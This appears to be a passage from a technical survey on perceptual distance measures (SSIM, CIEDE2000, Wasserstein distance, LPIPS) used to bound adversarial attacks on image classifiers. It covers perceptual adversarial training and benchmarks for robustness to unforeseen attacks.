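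PASS suits attacks that only have to look plausible, because it can score two images as similar even when one is visibly shifted or tilted in a side-by-side comparison. It can also give a high score to images with different labels. A half-turn is a homography, so a perfect alignment would give a 6 and the 9 made by turning it upside down a score near 1. PASS scores stAdv's local warps too low, because a homography has only eight adjustable numbers and moves the whole picture at once, so it cannot undo them.

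*Adversarial Robustness* (2017) computes PASS on greyscale versions of the images, so a recolouring that keeps every pixel's grey level gets a perfect score. The paper's alignment takes up to 100 search steps per comparison, which is fine for sorting finished images but would be slow inside an attack that makes thousands of comparisons.

### Attacks that maximise SSIM

Hameed and György skipped the alignment and used SSIM itself to limit an attack. They minimised a loss that reaches zero once the network makes a mistake, and they set one minimum for the luminance term and another for the combined contrast and structure term. Separate minimums make the search easier because the images that meet each one form a convex set under mild conditions, whereas those that meet a minimum for SSIM as a whole do not. The search penalises violations of the minimums but does not strictly rule them out.

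They tried starting the attack from the unaltered image and from the output of the elastic net attack, which penalises a mixture of L1 and L2 distance. The second version then improves the SSIM of that output.

Their MNIST network was adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Projected gradient descent within that budget fooled it on only 7% of test digits, while the elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or nearly all of them. However, only projected gradient descent had an L∞ limit. A fairer comparison counts only successful images with an SSIM of at least 0.8, and the other three attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time. So the L∞ training gave little protection against altered digits that are close to the originals as measured by SSIM.

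One altered 3 shows what SSIM adds:

| Attack on the same digit | L1 | L2 | L∞ | SSIM | Appearance, as Hameed and György describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 | Nearly destroyed |
| SSIM, starting from elastic net | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 | Easy to recognise |

For CIFAR-10 they attacked three adversarially trained networks, including the one from Mądry and colleagues. With no minimum SSIM, both SSIM attacks fooled all three networks on every image. The most resistant network used feature scattering, which makes training examples by disturbing the network's internal features. Against that network, the SSIM attack succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than the elastic net attack when images had to have an SSIM of at least 0.8, and about 20 points more often at 0.9. On MNIST, the elastic net attack did as well as the SSIM attack for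 minimums up to 0.8 and slightly better for higher ones, although it does not take SSIM into account.

SSIM also helped discard images that the attack had changed too much. When Hameed and György raised the L∞ budget to 20/255 on CIFAR-10, some aeroplane and deer images with low SSIM scores now showed a frog, a dog or a bird, so the drop in accuracy overstated the networks' errors. Projected gradient descent produces a new image at every step. Keeping the successful image with the highest SSIM raised the attack's success rate by 6 to 11 points when images had to score at least 0.8.

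Hameed and György judged from the pictures that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep a CIFAR-10 class recognisable, but that changes could be visible even at 0.95 or more. A high minimum SSIM therefore keeps the label in most cases but doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible. These thresholds don't transfer well between datasets, because Hameed and György average the score over the three colour channels, which they believe raises it for colour images.

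The human evidence on SSIM is mixed. In the L2 study by Sharif and colleagues, people labelled high-SSIM images correctly more often, but in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, SSIM failed as a threshold for what people notice. Some tools that protect pictures from automated recognition still use SSIM to limit how much they change an image.

### High scores for different faces, low scores for the same horse

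Sharif and colleagues also collected pairs of images on which SSIM is plainly wrong. The slightly rotated and shifted horse that a network classified as a truck has an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. Two pictures of different animals score 0.89, and a portrait in which the researchers swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig scores 0.95.

For comparison, they added uniform noise to the original animal picture and portrait. The noisy copies, which still show the same animal and person, scored 0.77 and 0.87. Any minimum score low enough to accept the noisy portrait would therefore also accept the swapped face.

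Averaging the window scores explains much of this. If a twentieth of the windows score 0 and the others score 1, the image scores 0.95, even if that twentieth contains the face. Using the worst window instead of the average would detect the swap, but it would also reject a picture in which a single sharp edge had moved by one pixel. Meeting an SSIM threshold is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, for much the same reasons as with an L2 threshold.

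### Colour difference as a penalty

SSIM captures little about colour, whether it is computed on a greyscale version of the image or on each channel separately. Yet equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, illustrate this with a small patch of bright green. Random noise of up to 15 steps is visible in the green channel, but the same noise is not visible in the blue channel, even though every Lp distance is the same in both cases.

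Their remedy was CIEDE2000, a formula that the International Commission on Illumination developed for the perceived difference between two colours:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}}$$

Here $\Delta L'$, $\Delta C'$ and $\Delta H'$ are the differences in lightness, chroma (how vivid a colour is) and hue. The weights $S_L$, $S_C$ and $S_H$ come from large studies of human colour vision and vary with the colours involved. $R_T$ corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue, and the $k$ factors are normally 1. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rough guide to the resulting colour difference. Below 1 people can't see it, between 1 and 2 they see it on close inspection, from 2 to 10 they see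 it at a glance, and above 10 the colours are clearly different.

Zhao and colleagues calculate $\Delta E_{00}$ at every pixel and take the L2 norm of the results. Their PerC-C&W attack is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with this norm in place of the L2 distance. Their other attack, PerC-AL, is faster. While the network classifies the image correctly, each step pushes the image towards misclassification. Once the network misclassifies it, each step reduces the colour difference. The image crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, and the attack keeps the successful version with the smallest norm.

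They tested the attacks against Inception V3 on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. All the attacks below succeeded every time. The last column is the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel, calculated from the totals.

| Attack | L2 | L∞, out of 255 | Total colour difference | Per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 2.51 | 1.59 | 318.0 | 1.06 |
| Carlini and Wagner, longest search | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.4 | 0.38 |
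| PerC-C&W, longest search | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.8 | 0.23 |

PerC-C&W cut the colour difference by about 40%, although its L2 distance was a third larger and its largest single change nearly twice as large. The attack with by far the smallest L∞ distance had the largest colour difference. With the shortest search, however, PerC-C&W doubled the L2 distance and reduced the colour difference by only 6%. In a second set of results, in their supplementary material (2020), the L2 distance rose from 0.41 to 0.56 with the longest search, while the colour difference fell from 54 to 33.

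These figures show that a small Lp distance is not necessary for a small colour difference, but they are weaker evidence about what people see. By the rough guide, the typical pixel in Carlini and Wagner's attack was already below the visible threshold, so there was little room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the colour distance to matter mainly when an attacker wants the network to be confidently wrong, which requires larger changes. They also recommend it for smooth areas of saturated colour, such as a blue sky, where there is no texture to mask the changes made by structure-based methods. For pictures with both smooth and textured areas, they combine the two approaches.

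Like Lp distance, CIEDE2000 compares images one pixel at a time. The score for a change depends on the pixel's colour but not on its neighbours, so a faint letter on a plain wall scores the same as those pixel changes scattered across the wall as specks. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) found a related weakness. PerC-AL's colour difference was about 40% lower than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it changed the coarse, low-frequency part of the image more than twice as much. CIEDE2000 is also a poor limit for deliberate recolouring, which it scores as a very large change.

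CIEDE2000 is harder to optimise than a norm. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) points out that it is not an Lp distance in any colour space and involves complicated nonconvex steps. To save computation, the paper uses ordinary distance in CIELAB, an older colour space, which Zhao and colleagues consider less faithful to human vision than CIEDE2000.

### Wasserstein distance: the cost of moving brightness

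Neither SSIM nor CIEDE2000 treats a small movement as a small change. Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, does. It treats brightness as a material and measures how much work it takes to rearrange one image into another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, first scale the images so that their pixel values add up to 1, and then define

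$$W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

$\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The constraints ensure that everything leaves from $x$ and arrives as $x'$. A budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two. (Sen and colleagues tested a different version, between histograms.)

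If a white digit on a black background slides sideways by one pixel, all of its brightness moves by one pixel, so the transport distance is exactly 1. But the L∞ distance jumps to nearly its maximum as soon as a sharp edge moves.

Projected gradient descent has to bring the image back inside the budget after every step, and with Wasserstein distance each return is a large optimisation problem. The table Π has one entry for every pair of pixels, over a million per colour channel for a 32-by-32 image. To make the problem manageable, Wong and colleagues allowed brightness to move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood and added an entropy term that favours spreading the movement over many routes. Their method, projected Sinkhorn iteration, uses the entropy term to find an approximate solution quickly by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table.

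At a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A network adversarially trained with the attack kept 76% accuracy against it. The accuracy of a network trained for provable robustness to L∞ changes of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%.

The robustness figures did not hold up against later attacks. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, found that the approximate projection pulled images much too far towards the original. In a test with random data and a budget of 0.5, it returned points at distances between 0.27 and 0.44. They replaced it with an exact projection. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, kept a version of the approximation but used larger steps that follow the full gradient instead of only its sign.

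| Network | Budget | Accuracy, projected Sinkhorn attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% (Wu and colleagues) |
| MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | about 0.25 | 91% | 8% (Hu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained | about 0.1 | 82% | 20% (Hu and colleagues) |

Hu and colleagues add up the distances for the three colour channels, so their CIFAR-10 budget isn't exactly comparable with the others. Even so, most of the robustness measured with the first attack clearly came from its weak search, and the L∞-trained network's 61% may well be too high for the same reason. Overestimating robustness in this way is more likely when the budget is hard to compute.

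Training with the stronger attacks improved robustness. Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 56.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.005, compared with 41.2% for one trained with projected Sinkhorn. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.5, the accuracies were 59.7% and 0.6%.

### Total brightness, and which changes are cheap

Scaling both images to the same total pixel value before comparing them hides changes in overall brightness. Hu and colleagues divided every pixel value of the MNIST test digits by 30, which turns white into a grey only 8 steps above black on a 255-step scale. After scaling, the dimmed digits are identical to the originals, so their Wasserstein distance is 0. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits.

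Hu and colleagues closed the loophole by requiring the altered image to have the same total brightness as the original. But this rule is too strict, because it forbids raising one pixel by a single step without lowering another, however large the budget.

Attacks must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Moving brightness into a pixel that is already white pushes its value above 1. Earlier attacks clipped the excess, as L∞ attacks do, but clipping destroys some of the brightness and can increase the distance. With a stronger attack, Hu and colleagues found that clipped images exceeded their distance budget by 50% on average. Wu and colleagues added a final correction that brings images back within both the pixel range and the budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the network's accuracy under attack was 42.6% when they ignored the pixel range and 63.4% when they enforced it.

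Even when calculated correctly, Wasserstein distance favours some changes that people can easily see. In a uniform grey 32-by-32 image with all values at 0.5, moving 0.1 from every second pixel to its neighbour produces a checkerboard of 0.4 and 0.6, at a distance of 0.1 from the original. A soft gradient from 0.45 at the left edge to 0.55 at the right is at a distance of about 0.53, because brightness has to move across the picture. The gradient could pass for uneven lighting, but the checkerboard is much harder to overlook because neighbouring pixels differ by 51 levels on the 8-bit scale.

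The distance also permits less than its definition suggests. Brightness that moves at all moves by at least one pixel, and each unit moved changes the L1 distance by at most 2. With equal totals, therefore,

$$\|x - x'\|_1 \leq 2\,\varepsilon\,\|x\|_1$$

so every Wasserstein budget lies inside an L1 budget. It differs from L1 only by making long moves more expensive, and at 0.1 it is far too small to let a digit slide by even one pixel. Small budgets can still produce visible specks. On the grey image, 0.005 is enough to empty about five pixels in each channel into their neighbours, which leaves five black dots beside five white ones.

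Wu and colleagues found that accurate attacks with small budgets tend to move only a few pixels. Wong and colleagues had reported that Wasserstein changes follow the shapes in a picture, which made them seem more natural than L∞ noise. But Wu and colleagues could reproduce that pattern only with a large entropy term, so it seems to have been a side effect of the approximation. Hu and colleagues report that networks trained against Wasserstein changes do not resist real-world distortions, though such resistance had been one of the main hopes for the measure.

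### Certificates for Wasserstein budgets

Many certification methods start from the range of values each pixel can take and propagate those ranges through the network. Wong and colleagues explain why this fails for Wasserstein budgets. Moving all of one pixel's brightness to its neighbours, or theirs to it, uses very little of the budget. Considered separately, almost every pixel can therefore reach its minimum or maximum, so the ranges exclude almost nothing.

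Levine and Feizi avoided the problem in 2019 with Wasserstein smoothing, a form of the randomized voting also used to certify shifts and rotations. Any rearrangement of brightness on a grid can be described as flows between neighbouring pixels. If distance is counted in horizontal and vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance equals the smallest total flow that produces the rearrangement. Their method adds random noise to the flows instead of the pixel values, so applying a known certificate for L1 changes to the flows gives a certificate for Wasserstein distance. The clipping error that Hu and colleagues criticise also occurs in this work's attacks, but it affects only the measured attack results and not the proof.

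### Hearing thresholds in audio

Attacks on speech recognition can use a limit with a firmer basis in human perception. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression also uses. Schönherr and colleagues (2018) calculated hearing thresholds for each moment and frequency of a recording and kept their changes largely below them. Qin and colleagues (2019) penalised any part of a change that exceeded the masking threshold. These thresholds vary with the recording, whereas an L∞ budget allows the same maximum change in quiet and loud passages. The limit still applies to the difference between the original and altered recordings, so delaying a whole recording by a few milliseconds can break it even though no listener would notice.

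## Learned perceptual distance as a threat model

SSIM, CIEDE2000 and Wasserstein distance each build in a few hand-picked facts about vision. A learned perceptual metric instead compares a neural network's internal activations for two images. The best known is learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Two years later, other researchers used LPIPS in place of the Lp norm to limit the size of perturbations in attacks and adversarial training.

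### How LPIPS compares two images

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and at each position a list of activations, one for each pattern that the layer responds to. LPIPS runs both images through the same network and scales every list to length 1. If $\hat{y}^l_{ij}$ is the scaled list in layer $l$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the distance is

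$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^l_{ij} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{ij}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid, and $w_l$ gives each activation in the layer a weight. In the simplest version all the weights are 1.

Suppose a layer has only two activations per position, and at one position the original image produces 3 and 4. Scaling turns these into 0.6 and 0.8. If the altered image produces 6 and 8, scaling gives the same pair, so the position adds nothing to the distance. If it produces 4 and 3, the pair becomes 0.8 and 0.6, and the position adds $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the relative sizes of the activations at each position and ignores changes in their overall strength.

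The weights can come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers, each of which took roughly three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, colour changes, small warps, JPEG compression and the output of networks that sharpen or colour pictures. They used small patches so that people would judge low-level appearance and pay less attention to what the picture showed.

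The table shows how often each measure matched people's choices, averaged over six sets of test patches. The AlexNet row uses an ordinary classifier without learned weights.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| AlexNet activations | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, and AlexNet scores about halfway between L2 and a second person. A measure can score higher than the last row, however. If 80% of people prefer one patch, two random people agree 68% of the time, while a measure that always picks the majority's choice scores 80%.

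Learning the weights raised scores on the output of real image-processing programs by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Retraining the whole network on the judgements improved its scores on the kinds of distortion in its training data but lowered them on the output of those programs. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones. Networks trained without labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well as classifiers. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that features useful for one visual task tend to be useful for judging similarity too.

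In a second experiment, people saw a patch and a distorted copy for one second each and said whether the two were the same. The measures that did well on the first task also did well on this one (a correlation of 0.93 across measures). However, the dataset contains no changes optimised to fool a network, which are the changes an attack budget has to limit.

### A budget measured in activations

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, begin with an ideal budget. If a true perceptual distance $d^*$ existed, with a threshold $\varepsilon^*$ below which people could not tell two images apart, an attacker who had to stay unseen could use any image within $\varepsilon^*$ of the original. This is the "indistinguishable" sense of sameness, so it excludes a visible sticker that leaves the label intact. Nobody can compute $d^*$, so they replace it with LPIPS. Their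 neural perceptual threat model allows an altered image $x'$ if

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\phi$ joins all the scaled activations into one long vector, after dividing each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions. They leave out the learned weights. Their distance is then the square root of the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' formula, so a value of 0.5 here corresponds to 0.25 there, and LPIPS figures from different papers may not be comparable.

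Laidlaw and colleagues usually tested with a budget of 0.5, measured with AlexNet. If the change is spread evenly over five layers, this budget lets each list of activations turn by about 13 degrees from its original direction. They note that the true threshold may differ from image to image, but their threat model uses the same budget, ε, for all images.

### The projected attack and the Lagrangian attack

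An L∞ attacker can find the best small step from the sign of the gradient and clip the perturbation to keep it within the budget. Neither shortcut works for LPIPS, because a network computes the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues propose two attacks that work without these shortcuts.

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats both the loss and the activations as linear for the length of one step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and let $J$ be the table of how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. The best step of perceptual size η solves

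$$\max_\delta \; g \cdot \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \leq \eta, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta^* = \eta\, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|(J^+)^\top g\|_2}$$

The denominator, in which $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$, only sets the length of the step. The direction comes from $(J^\top J)^{-1} g$, which gives more weight to pixel changes that hardly affect the activations. Suppose two pixel values affect separate activations and raise the loss equally fast, but the second changes its activations ten times as fast as the first. The attack then moves the first value a hundred times as far as the second, whereas the L∞ sign step would move both by the same amount.

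For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ has more than 20 billion entries. PPGD avoids building it by running five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by a few vectors. After each step, the attack brings the image back inside the budget with an approximate projection. In one comparison, a perceptually trained network kept 45.2% accuracy against PPGD when the projection searched along the line back to the original image, but only 28.7% when the projection was based on Newton's method.

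The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) turns the budget into a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner had done for Lp distances. It searches for the image that maximises

$$\max_{i \neq y} \big(z_i(x') - z_y(x')\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class. The first term is positive when some wrong class outscores the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. The search runs five times, starting with λ at 0.01 and multiplying it by ten whenever the resulting image lies outside the budget. If the final image is still outside, the attack projects it back inside.

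An attacker can also use LPIPS without a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues add it as a penalty to existing attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. Versions that instead penalised SSIM or a measure based on mean squared error fooled the network equally often. They judged from example pictures that both left visible noise, which with SSIM collected along edges, while the LPIPS changes were invisible and sometimes resembled a shift in lighting. When classifiers were given only the LPIPS change, their output matched the label of the original or altered picture 73% to 87% of the time, compared with 36% to 48% for the ordinary L2 attack. LPIPS therefore seems to encourage large changes with recognisable structure, which pixel norms would forbid.

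### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) works like Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, but limits the size of changes in LPIPS. To find the worst permitted change to each training image, Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version of LPA that raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single run. It skips the final projection, so some training images exceed the limit. With ten steps, it needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 10 of each for ordinary projected gradient descent.

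In externally bounded PAT, a separate trained network, such as AlexNet, measures the distance. In self-bounded PAT, the network being trained measures it with its own activations, so the distance changes during training. Both variants attack only the training images that the network being trained already classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, restricting the attacks this way in the self-bounded version raised accuracy on unaltered images from 74.5% to 82.4% but lowered robustness by about five points.

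### Whether people see the permitted changes

To check that LPIPS tracks what people notice in adversarial images, Laidlaw and colleagues ran a same-or-different experiment with photographs from ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset of ImageNet. Participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for one second, then said whether the two pictures were the same. The researchers made the altered pictures with seven attacks, each run at three budgets against a network trained to resist it. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

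| Attack | "Different", small budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise (2, 4, 8 steps out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to stored JPEG values | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv warps | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People called two identical pictures "different" 4.1% of the time, so most of the small budgets come close to invisibility. The medium ones often do not. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as imperceptible and treat budgets with the same label as about equally visible, but at the medium budget people noticed LPA about three times as often as PPGD, although both attacks had the same LPIPS limit. They noticed ReColorAdv more often still. (PPGD may have used less of its allowance on average.)

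For each attack and budget, the researchers then compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. When LPIPS used AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94, higher than for any other measure they tried, including L2 and SSIM. Even distances from a network with random weights correlated with people's answers better than L2 did.

The strong correlation is between averages over groups of pictures, but a budget is applied to each picture separately. Suppose half of an attack's pictures are at an LPIPS distance of 0.2 from their originals and the other half at 0.8, and people notice the changes in half of all the pictures. The averages are the same whether people notice the changes in all the distant pictures and none of the near ones, or the reverse, but LPIPS would be a good budget only in the first case. Raising an attack's budget also tends to increase both distance and visibility,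 so almost any sensible measure would show some correlation across three budgets. The SCOOTER study later found only weak correlations for single pictures, though its viewers did not have the originals for comparison.

The visibility figures support the claim that LPA is a strong attack. At its small budget, LPA fooled a network trained against it on 76.5% of images, and people noticed 14% of its changes. At its medium budget, stAdv was about as visible, at 17%, but fooled a network trained against stAdv on 34.7% of images.

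### What perceptual training gained and cost

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT mainly against attacks not used in training. On ImageNet-100, these were L∞ and L2 noise, changes to stored JPEG values, stAdv and ReColorAdv, all at their medium budgets. All the networks were ResNet-50s. The one given ordinary training classified 89.1% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 2.4% under ReColorAdv and none under the other attacks.

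| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

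Self-bounded PAT reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training, even though the L2 and L∞ networks had each trained on one of the five attacks. The improvement over L2 training comes almost entirely from warps and recolouring. The AlexNet-bounded and L2-trained networks are within a percentage point of each other in accuracy on each of the other three attacks and on unaltered images.

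Laidlaw and colleagues explain the wider protection by measuring how far each attack moves an image. The attacks' L∞ and L2 distances differ enormously, so a pixel budget large enough to include the warps would be much too large for noise. The attacks' LPIPS distances are similar, so a moderate LPIPS budget can cover all of them. Compared with L∞ and L2 training, PAT also reduced the harm from random blur, weather effects and similar corruptions of ImageNet-100 photographs.

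Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 89.1% with ordinary training to 72.6% with self-bounded PAT. Against L∞ noise, PAT's accuracy was 45.0%, about eleven points lower than that of a network trained for that noise. Against LPA, the attack most like the one used in training, it was only 2.4%. PAT performed much better against attacks it had not been trained on than against a thorough search within the kind of budget used in its training, because the LPIPS budget permits many changes that none of the five other attacks would make.

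On CIFAR-10, the best alternative to PAT was a network trained on the worst of four attacks for each image, and the test used the same four attacks. Its union accuracy was 21.4%. Self-bounded PAT scored 21.9% in a quarter of the training time. AlexNet-bounded PAT scored 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the network trained on all four attacks.

These CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on how much the training images are altered. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the missing projection to self-bounded training, which kept every altered image within the budget, union accuracy dropped from 21.9% to 5.8%. Most of the loss was in resistance to warps. Lowering the AlexNet-bounded budget from 1 to 0.7 reduced union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7%. Training directly on stAdv with twice its usual budget protected against stAdv better than PAT (76.1% against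 64.5%), but left the network defenceless against nearly everything else. LPIPS does seem to help protect against different kinds of change, but some of PAT's advantage comes from training on larger changes than its nominal budget suggests.

### A network that measures its own budget

Self-bounded PAT uses one network both as the classifier and as the measure of similarity, so the measured distance can be too small or too large. If the network does not respond to a feature that people rely on, changing that feature adds nothing to the distance. Training may then attach the old label to an image that people would label differently, which is the mistake that large L∞ budgets cause on MNIST. If the network's activations shift sharply in response to a change that nobody can see, that change may fall outside the budget, and the network is then not trained to resist it. Sen and colleagues had found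 a similar effect in Inception V3, where noise designed to disrupt the network produced far larger distances in its activations than equally noticeable red dots did.

In principle, a network's task could become easier if the network became more sensitive, since fewer images would then lie within ε. Training does not directly reward this, because each update only lowers the loss on altered images the attack has already found.

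In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, measured robustness depended heavily on which network was used to measure perceptual distance. They attacked a PAT-trained network with LPA, first using its own activations to set the limit and then using AlexNet's. AlexNet's distances are about twice as large, so they set the limits at 0.25 and 0.5 respectively to make them comparable. Depending on the projection, the network kept 39.6% or 53.8% accuracy with the limit based on its own activations, and 4.2% or 2.4% with the limit based on AlexNet's. A robustness score based on a model's own activations can therefore be far too high, and the main results use AlexNet for every perceptual attack.

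The circularity can't explain the gains against stAdv, ReColorAdv and the other unseen attacks, because none of them uses LPIPS. But it limits what we can conclude from scores against PPGD and LPA, because a network trained with AlexNet's distance has an advantage over networks that weren't when the attacks are bounded by that same distance.

Using a fixed external network keeps the distance from changing during training, but AlexNet is also only a stand-in for human vision, and attackers can fool it too. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance perfectly aligned with human labels would already solve the classification task, so this difficulty was to be expected. LPIPS measures similarity with a network that has solved that task approximately, so it inherits some of that network's mistakes.

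### Benchmarks for unforeseen attacks

Five attacks are a small sample of those a defender might face, and researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks used to test it. A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks gives them less room to choose ones that favour their defence. Kang, Sun and colleagues proposed one of the first such benchmarks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a year before PAT. Defenders may train a network on L∞ or L2 noise, and the benchmark then tests it with L1 noise, elastic warps, changes to stored JPEG values, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of wavy stripes). The last three attacks adjust the fog, flakes or stripes to mislead the network as much as possible.

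Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark divides a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that networks trained on the same attack achieve. For an attack $A$ at six strengths, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the network at strength } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy after training on } A}$$

An ordinary network averaged 14.0 over the six unforeseen attacks, compared with 42.3 for the best L∞-trained network and 50.7 for the best L2-trained one. Raising the L∞ training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the score against L∞ noise from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the six attacks from 42.2 to 31.8.

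In a later version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks outside the Lp family. The main score, UA2, is the plain average of a network's accuracy under eight of them at medium strength. These include warps, JPEG changes, snow, Gabor noise, wood-grain rings, coloured polygons, pixelation and the coloured bars of a corrupted file. The researchers checked with people that the altered pictures still showed the same thing. Many of the changes are obvious, so the benchmark tests whether a network resists changes that preserve the label, which is a broader demand than PAT's goal of resisting changes that people can't see.

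| Network on ImageNet | Unaltered | L∞ noise, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |

The ConvNeXt network, which is larger and more recent and was trained on more data, had no resistance to L∞ noise but still beat both adversarially trained ResNets on the unforeseen attacks. DINOv2, a large vision model that learned its features without labels, did best at about 27%. Laidlaw and colleagues compared training methods on a ResNet-50, but these figures suggest that the network and its training data can matter as much as the budget.

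Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested PAT itself, along with fifteen other defended CIFAR-10 networks. They used nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included the three common kinds of Lp noise, stAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic warps and a combination of PPGD and LPA. Like Kang and colleagues, they divide a network's accuracy by that of a network trained on the attack in question, in this case a small ResNet-18. They then report both the average ratio and the lowest:

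$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{A} \frac{\text{accuracy of the network under } A}{\text{accuracy of a specialist under } A}$$

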